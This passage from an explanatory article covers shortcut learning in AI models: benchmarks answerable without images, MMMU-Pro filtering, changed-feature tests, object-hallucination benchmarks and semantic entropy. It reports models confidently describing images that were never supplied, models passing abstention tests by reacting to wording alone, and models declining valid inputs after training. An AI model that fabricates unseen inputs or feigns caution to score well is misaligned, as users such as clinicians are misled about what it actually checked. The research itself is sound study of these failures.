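| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The JAMA scores fell little, probably because many of the questions can be answered from the text alone, as the clinicians who reviewed the benchmark also judged. Answering this way is legitimate, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

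The last column is more worrying because GPT-5 got 37.7% without the image, while random guessing among the five options would give 20%. The options seem to have helped. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with answers to other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer, which was the right response to a missing image.

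Benchmarks for newer models have similar weaknesses. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when given no images. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks, most of them meant to test reasoning over several images. A single image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the question text alone was enough for another 3.0%.

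Other new benchmarks do much better. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests visual reasoning with 522 tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and other media and 6.6% without them. Without the media, the model passed 67 tasks in at least one of three attempts but only four in all three. This suggests lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, because a reliable cue would have worked every time.

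The effect of removing images can also vary widely within a benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), scores on some tasks fell by up to 60 percentage points without images, while scores on others barely changed. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice counting task with a fixed layout.

Models can also use shortcuts on tests of abstention. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions about images. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a classifier given only the question text separated the two perfectly, because the benchmark's makers had created the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard wording. A model could learn to respond "I don't know" to that wording and appear cautious without checking any image.

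The result is easiest to interpret if the evaluator removes one thing at a time. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) hides the question text but keeps the answer options and the required output format. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, tests models once without the image and once without the question.

But some shortcuts are in the input that the test removes. A pneumonia model that relies on a metal token would fail without the X-ray, just as a model that reads the lungs would. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator has to change part of the image and keep the rest.

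### How MMMU-Pro removes shortcuts

Benchmark makers can also use a removed-input test to filter out weak questions. MMMU is a collection of about 11,500 college-level questions with images, most with four options. Text-only models could answer some of them, either because the image didn't matter or because the options gave the answer away. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, built a harder version in three steps:

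1. They gave the questions without images to four text-only models, ten times each, and required an answer every time. They removed any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times, then sampled 1,800 of the rest, 60 from each of 30 subjects.
2. They increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people checked them in two rounds. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear link to their images, which left 1,730.
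3. They made a second version of every question as a photograph or screenshot, so the model receives no separate text and has to read the question from the picture.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell at each step:

| Version | GPT-4o | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original MMMU, validation set | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| Filtered, usually four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| Filtered, up to ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
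| Question inside the picture | 49.7% | 12.4% |

The score fell partly because the odds of guessing correctly were lower. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 53% of the filtered questions and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten. It scored 54.0% with ten. The remaining five-point gap could be due to the loss of cues, or to new wrong options that were harder to reject.

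The last step also tests more than shortcuts. VILA-1.5-40B, an open model, dropped from 35.9% to 14.1% when the question moved into the picture, which may mean it had trouble reading the text. A human score could have shown whether the new questions were harder for everyone, but Yue and colleagues estimated that score from people's answers to the original MMMU rather than having anyone take the new test.

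The filter catches only questions that the four models behind it could usually answer, so a stronger model may find cues that they missed.

### Changing one feature

In a changed-feature test, the evaluator changes only the suspected cue, or makes the cue and the intended feature indicate different answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but standard image networks label it an elephant, which shows that the networks give texture more weight than shape.

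Gu and colleagues made this kind of change to 40 NEJM questions. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this drop as reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers, and nearly all of those would now be wrong. GPT-5 got about half right, so it must often have responded to the new image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

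They also shuffled the options on the 175 questions that need an image. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions. It may have been using the position of the answer, but with the image it answered almost ten more questions correctly after the shuffle, so both changes could be chance.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, because both require the same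 reasoning.

But the new version may simply be harder. To answer the original question, a model only has to find the best option, but to choose "none of the other answers" it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that performance dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The drop was only 14.6% in mathematical reasoning, where a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed, but 48.1% in business ethics, where an imperfect option may still look acceptable. The title of a 2024 paper suggests an explanation: *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. People also tend to avoid "none of the above", according to educational research cited in *WiCkeD* (2025).

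Bedi and colleagues' result therefore shows that high scores on MedQA depend partly on the format, but it doesn't show that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Giving both versions to doctors would show how much harder the change makes the questions.

A model can also rely on the grammar of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech.

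To study this under controlled conditions, they trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia, using different sentence patterns for different subjects. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when they appeared in the pattern it had learned for their subject, but only 40% when they appeared in another subject's pattern. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the pattern stayed the same, accuracy was still 93%. Random words reduced it to 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough.

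The evidence for models already in use is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy was 69% with reworded versions of familiar prompt patterns and 36% with reworded versions of unfamiliar ones. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that the model was trained on the data in question. They also classed patterns as familiar or unfamiliar based on whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Any model sensitive to wording would therefore show some gap, even if it didn't link grammar to subject matter.

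### Testing on shifted data

Testing on data from a different source can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Zech and colleagues could find that their pooled model did worse in Indiana without needing to know about metal tokens. But such a test changes many things at once, so it can't identify the cue by itself, and a fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with a shortcut. Zech and colleagues needed the experiment with controlled pneumonia rates to explain the drop in Indiana.

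Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of this kind needs a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution. Testing a network on random noise after training it on photographs involves a shift, but there is no right answer. They also want tests on which most current models do poorly. Such tests are a sensible way to find weaknesses, but because they are chosen for being hard, they can't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

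Shifted tests can also contain shortcuts. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test common sense without allowing shortcuts, but when language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found more of them than its designers had expected.

### Memorised test items

A model may also score well because of contamination, the leak of test items into its training data. It then recalls individual items rather than using a shortcut, which is a rule that also works on new items of the same kind. In Geirhos and colleagues' classification, memorisation belongs with the rules that fit only the training data. A leaked test can't reveal memorisation, because the test is part of the training data.

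An evaluator can separate the two by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones and then changing the suspected cue:

| What the model relies on | Original items | New items with the same cue | New items without the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised answers | High score | Low | Low |
| A shortcut | High | High | Low |
| The intended rule | High | High | High |

A model given the answer key to the river exam would have scored 100%, but it would have done worse on a second exam by the same writers. The cue-reader would have passed both. Artificial Analysis made a similar comparison between the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience and found almost no difference.

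Shaib and colleagues look for other signs in how a model's scores change with the wording of a prompt. A model that has memorised a prompt does well only with the exact wording. A model that has memorised a pair, such as Paris and France, should do well with every wording, including nonsense and sentence patterns from other subjects. A model that relies on sentence patterns does well until the pattern changes. In one of their tests, Llama 4 Maverick's scores stayed nearly the same across patterns, which they take as a sign of memorised pairs.

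Many medical results fit both explanations. Gu and colleagues point out that many of their benchmark questions are publicly available online, so models may have memorised them. GPT-5's failure after the wrong options were changed also fits both, because when a question asks only "What is the diagnosis?", a model may recognise an item it has seen before by its options.

### Disputes over what counts as a shortcut

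Calling a rule a shortcut assumes that someone knows what the intended rule is. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this is "in the eye of the beholder". The network could sort the star and moon pictures by either shape or location, and a designer who wanted to sort them by layout would have been happy with the location rule. People usually agree on the intended rule for stars and cows, but in medicine the best rule may be one that no doctor uses, because a pattern that looks odd to a radiologist could be a real sign of disease.

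A cue may also be legitimate evidence. Gu and colleagues say a model takes a shortcut when it diagnoses pneumonia from "productive cough" and "fever" without examining the X-ray, but a doctor would rightly use those symptoms too. Even the hospital is informative, since a patient at Mount Sinai was more likely to have pneumonia than one at NIH. It is a poor basis for screening because it can't separate sick patients from healthy ones within the same hospital, and the pneumonia rates a model learned at two hospitals may not apply at a third. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on where and for what purpose people will use the model.

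This makes it hard to clean a dataset by deleting every example that contains a cue. As Gururangan and colleagues note, a dog really is an animal, so removing the easy examples could prevent a model from learning that relationship. Deletion can also create a new cue. If a developer removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would suggest that a hypothesis was true or possible. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead, so that "no" appears about equally often in true, possible and false hypotheses.

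## How shortcut learning differs from hallucination

An evaluator identifies a hallucination by checking a model's output against a reference. That check can miss a shortcut, because a shortcut is a flaw in the rule that produced the output, and a bad rule can still produce a correct output. To find a shortcut, the evaluator has to work out which rule the model followed.

Shortcut learning can occur in more kinds of model than hallucination, which requires a model that generates content. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector learned a shortcut, although it produces only a score for each X-ray.

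| | Hallucination | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can a correct answer be a case? | Not on a factual question, though a true addition to a summary can be | Yes, and on the standard test most cases are correct |
| Can one output reveal it? | Yes, if the evaluator has the reference | No, the evaluator has to compare outputs for different inputs |
| Effect on accuracy | Scores zero, the same as an abstention | Raises the score on the standard test, then fails when the cue changes |
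| Typical cause | Missing information, false training data or a guess | A cue that predicts the right answer in the training data |
| More data of the same kind | Helps if it contains the missing fact | Leaves the cue as useful as before |
| Test that exposes it | Checking claims against the reference | Removing or changing the cue |
| Remedy | Supplying the information or rewarding abstention | Training on examples where the cue gives the wrong answer |

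Accuracy on the standard test therefore gives a developer no reason to remove either one.

### Four cases

A model's output can involve a shortcut, a hallucination, both or neither.

| | True output | False output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shortcut** | A right diagnosis read from a hospital mark | "A yellow banana" for a picture of a green one |
| **No shortcut** | A correct answer reached by the intended rule | An invented birthday for an obscure person |

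Suppose a model reports pneumonia because an X-ray shows the metal token of a hospital with many pneumonia cases, and the patient does have pneumonia. The diagnosis is correct, so it isn't a hallucination, but the model would probably give a healthy patient from the same hospital the same diagnosis. If the model also reports a shadow in the left lung when the shadow is in the right, that claim is a hallucination even though the diagnosis is correct. An evaluator therefore has to judge each claim separately.

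The invented birthday is false, but no cue led the model to it, because a name carries no information about a date.

The banana example involves both shortcut learning and hallucination. Most bananas that people write about or photograph are yellow, so a model can usually name the colour correctly without using the picture. When the banana is green, the same shortcut produces a false description.

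A model that detects pneumonia by examining the lungs is neither hallucinating nor relying on a shortcut, though its report may be identical to that of a model that relies on a hospital's mark on the image.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Tests of object hallucination provide some of the best evidence on cases like the banana. A model that reports an absent object has made a false statement, and the object it names can indicate which shortcut led to the error.

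An older measure, CHAIR, counts how many of the objects mentioned in a model's captions are missing from the picture, or how many captions mention at least one missing object. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the result depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked the open model LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its captions became longer and the share that mentioned a missing object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

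They proposed asking yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are in the picture and half concern absent ones. Their method, POPE, chooses the absent objects in three ways:

- **Random.** Any object that the picture lacks.
- **Popular.** The objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this picture.
- **Adversarial.** Missing objects that often appear alongside what the picture does show. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene.

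Comparing a model's answers on the three sets can reveal a shortcut. If the model reports absent skis in snowboarding scenes more often than absent objects picked at random, its answers depend partly on which objects usually appear together. Li and colleagues found that roughly half the hallucinated objects in four models' captions were among the ten most common of the collection's 80 kinds. For pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

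A wrong answer on POPE can also have a simpler cause, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever object the question names. LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the random questions and got 54% right.

Newer models do so well on POPE that it no longer separates them clearly, and some of its labels are wrong. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked 137 cases in which Google's PaliGemma had apparently reported an absent object. The object was present in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were unclear. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* argues that scores also depend on which tokens an evaluator accepts as a "yes" or "no".

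DASH searches a huge collection of web images for pictures in which a model detects an object that isn't there. For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest it, or an image generator makes pictures in which the tested model detects the object but a separate detector doesn't. DASH then retrieves real pictures similar to these descriptions or generated images, keeps those that cause the same error, and checks whether the pictures most similar to them cause it too. With three models and 380 kinds of object, it found more than 19,000 clusters of such pictures.

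Some clusters have an obvious explanation. PaliGemma reported water cannons in pictures of fireboats, which often carry them, and ptarmigans in pictures of the mountainsides where these birds live. Others are stranger, such as leopards in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, may partly explain this.

They turned the most widely effective pictures into a benchmark called DASH-B, and two people checked each picture to confirm that the object was absent. The table shows how often three models answered correctly when the object was absent.

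| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |

Two other models had already made this error on the pictures in DASH-B, so these scores don't measure how often it occurs with ordinary photographs. However, they show that models from different developers share many of the same false associations.

Augustin and colleagues then trained PaliGemma on pictures that had fooled it, with "no" as the right answer, and on pictures that did contain the objects. Its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. It improved on both kinds of picture, so it hadn't just learned to say "no" more often. Training on counterexamples is a remedy for shortcuts, so the improvement suggests that learned associations caused some of the hallucinations.

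### Descriptions of missing images

A model can also describe a picture that nobody gave it. *MIRAGE*, which found that models kept most of their benchmark accuracy without images, also examined what they write when the image is missing. Its 200 test questions are about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, but no picture is attached. Frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators often add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

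The paper calls this a "mirage" and distinguishes it from hallucination because the model invents the whole input and may still answer correctly. But the model's description is plausible content that nothing in the actual input supports, so it is also a hallucination in the usual sense, whether or not the final answer is correct.

These invented answers could do harm if an image fails to upload and nobody notices. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and common answers included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack.

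To test how well a model could answer from text alone, researchers trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison probably favoured the small model because it had been trained on that benchmark's questions. The model also wrote explanations, and some were indistinguishable from those in the answer key. It reached its correct answers by a shortcut, using only patterns in the text, while any description of the X-ray in its explanations was a hallucination.

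Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training can produce models that ignore images. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average training penalties is

I(A; V | Q)

The difference in average penalty between the best model that uses the image V and the best model that ignores it is the amount of information V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that always reads the colour correctly can have an average penalty of zero. A model that ignores the picture and gives "yellow" a probability of 90% has an average penalty of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If 99% of the bananas are yellow, the difference is only about 0.06. Adding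 more pictures with the same mix of colours wouldn't change the difference.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind cannot separate the two models. That is too strong unless the difference is practically zero, because even a small difference pushes training somewhat toward using the image. They argue more convincingly that the penalty never depends on how a model responds to a blank or unrelated picture, because the training pictures always match the questions.

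Their remedy is to add such pictures to the training data. They first trained the model to match questions with images. Then they showed it each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right picture, a black image, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. They trained it to decline to answer unless it had the right picture.

In 15 versions of this experiment, covering ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong pictures of the same kind as the right one, such as a different chest X-ray. Training the models to refuse in general didn't have this effect, so the drop seems to come from the mismatched pictures. However, in four training runs of the same model, the model also wrongly declined 3.5–25% of the valid pictures.

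A separate program can also compare the picture with the question and withhold the answer if they don't match. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models. The mirage rate was between 57.3% and 75.0% before the comparison was added, and the comparison alone reduced it to 7.5%. Combining it with other signals lowered the rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

The right remedy may depend on what happens inside the model. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that a model may either answer from the wording alone or internally represent a picture that doesn't exist. Removing telltale wording from the training data could help in the first case but probably not in the second. The researchers labelled responses as mirage-like if the model wrote nearly the same thing with and without the picture, and found that simple classifiers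 could partly recognise these responses from the model's internal activity.

The classifiers worked best on radiology questions with few clues in the text, which fits the idea of an imagined picture. But Ben-Levi and colleagues leave a causal test to future work. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model may examine a picture properly and still reach the answer the text suggests.

### Wrong answers despite the right facts

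Shortcuts may also explain some wrong answers to text-only questions, even when the model has learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question about a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. The description rules out Einstein, but his strong association with relativity may lead a model to choose him anyway.

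The researchers wrote 2,925 questions that ask a model to choose between two similar scientists, and asked separately about the two facts needed to decide. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 10.3% of the time. It chose wrongly 6.3% of the time when it had answered both factual questions correctly, compared with 37.2% when it had missed at least one. Across all models and settings, between 36% and 80% of wrong choices came after two correct answers to the factual questions. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

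Missing knowledge therefore explains only some of the errors. The evidence that shortcuts explain the rest is less direct, because the researchers didn't vary how often the associations appeared in the training data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results, since models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. The paper suggests that the errors come from narrower associations, such as one between a scientist and a particular award.

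A second set of 500 questions tests everyday decisions. In the paper's motivating example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is sensible for short distances but leaves the car at home. On questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Such errors are better described as shortcuts than as hallucinations, the paper's term, because "walk" is bad advice rather than a false statement.

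### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

The consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment compared two answers to the same question. An earlier method, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), measures how much several answers differ in meaning. They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw used to generate the answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right form of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

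The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can check.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. With five answers, it reaches its maximum of ln 5, or about 1.61, if they all differ in meaning. The answers in this table are invented for illustration.

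| Question | Five answers | Group sizes | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An obscure person's birthday | 3 July, July 3rd, 15 June, 1 January, 22 March | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| The target of sotorasib | G12C three times, G12D twice | 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| The colour of a green banana in a picture | "Yellow" in five different wordings | 5 | 0 |
| The capital of France | "Paris" in five different wordings | 5 | 0 |

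For the birthday, the calculation is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.33. Grouping by meaning matters because five wordings of "Paris" would otherwise be counted as five different answers.

Semantic entropy detects the invented birthday but gives the answer "yellow" for the banana the same score as the correct capital. Asking again changes only the random draw, not the picture or the question, so a model that relies on a shortcut can repeat its error every time. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude such errors from what the method is meant to detect, along with misconceptions learned from the training data. *HalluScan* (2026), however, describes low semantic entropy as suggesting "factual grounding", which is unsafe to conclude because a model can be consistently wrong.

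*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that Kossen and colleagues developed in 2024. The probes estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, which takes less computation because it reduces the need for repeated answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) aims to improve detection by training models to give more varied answers.

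A consistent error may remain hidden even with more varied answers or with estimates that take less computation. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these errors "stubborn hallucinations" and proposes a detector based on gradients, which measure how sharply a model's calculations respond to small changes.

### When a surname misleads the model

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, deliberately created a shortcut to study consistent errors. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise a program picked the attribute at random. They trained small models on texts about half of these people and kept others for testing.

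The detectors included measures of uncertainty and probes of the models' internal activity. Some worked well when ρ was zero, but most did poorly when it was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became harder as ρ rose. Larger models, with up to a billion weights, did no better.

When ρ is 0.9, a model that relies on the surname will be right about nine times in ten about people it has never encountered, so its confidence is well calibrated on average. It will be just as confident in the tenth case because nothing in the name marks that person as an exception. At that accuracy, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the error penalty is below nine points, so refusing isn't always the best response.

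Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models, including GPT-5. They asked each SimpleQA question ten times and measured how often the names in the question and the model's usual answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, the models gave the same answer more consistently and reported more confidence. In two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap.

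This evidence is weaker than the experiment with surnames. Names often appear together because they really are connected, so the overlap measures how strong an association is but not whether it is misleading.

### Is guessing a shortcut?

Guessing could itself be called a shortcut, because it raises accuracy on a standard test and fails when conditions change, for example when errors start to lose points. On a loose reading of Geirhos and colleagues' definition, the guesser in the river exam would count as a shortcut learner, like the cue-reader.

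But the cue-reader exploits the word "only" in the questions, while the guesser exploits the scoring. An examiner can change the questions or the scoring without changing the other. Removing "only" reduced the cue-reader's accuracy to 50% but left the guesser's at 80%.

Suppose the examiner instead keeps the original questions and deducts three points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The guesser should now leave four questions blank, because it has only a 50% chance on each. The cue-reader's rule is right 80% of the time, so it should keep using the cue despite the penalty.

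Shortcut learning and hallucination can contribute to the same answer. If a model says that an unfamiliar person whose surname ends in "-kov" was born in Russia, the scoring may explain why it answered at all, and the surname explains why it chose Russia. A developer could discourage the answer with a penalty, or use counterexamples to weaken the association between the surname and Russia.

*MIRAGE* also found that models behave differently when explicitly told to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction to guess lowered its score in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five. The researchers think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if an image were present. The instruction may instead have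 made it more cautious. In either case, evaluators who ask a model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

### How to diagnose a wrong answer

An evaluator with access to the model can investigate a wrong answer, such as "yellow" for the green banana, in six steps:

1. **Check the answer against a reference.** Confirm that the banana is green and that the grader hasn't made a mistake. If the answer is plausible but false, it is a hallucination, whatever caused it.
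2. **Ask again.** Repeat the question about ten times in new conversations. Varying answers suggest an arbitrary invention. If the answer stays the same, the cause may be a shortcut, a learned falsehood or a consistent error in reasoning.
3. **Test the necessary knowledge.** Ask for each relevant fact separately, then repeat the original question with those facts included. If the model lacks a fact and answers correctly once it is supplied, missing information was probably the cause. If it already had the facts, the problem lies in how it used them.
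4. **Remove the input that should matter.** If the model still answers "yellow" without the picture, it can produce that answer from the text alone.
5. **Change one feature at a time.** Show the model a green cup, then bananas of other colours. If it names the cup's colour correctly but calls every banana yellow, it is relying on the type of object. Several pictures are necessary, because a single error could be a misreading.
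6. **Change the scoring.** Offer "I don't know" as an option, first without a penalty for errors and then with a large one. If the model abstains only when there is a penalty, it was probably guessing. If it abstains as soon as the option appears, it may be responding to the wording, as the models in Moon's experiments did.
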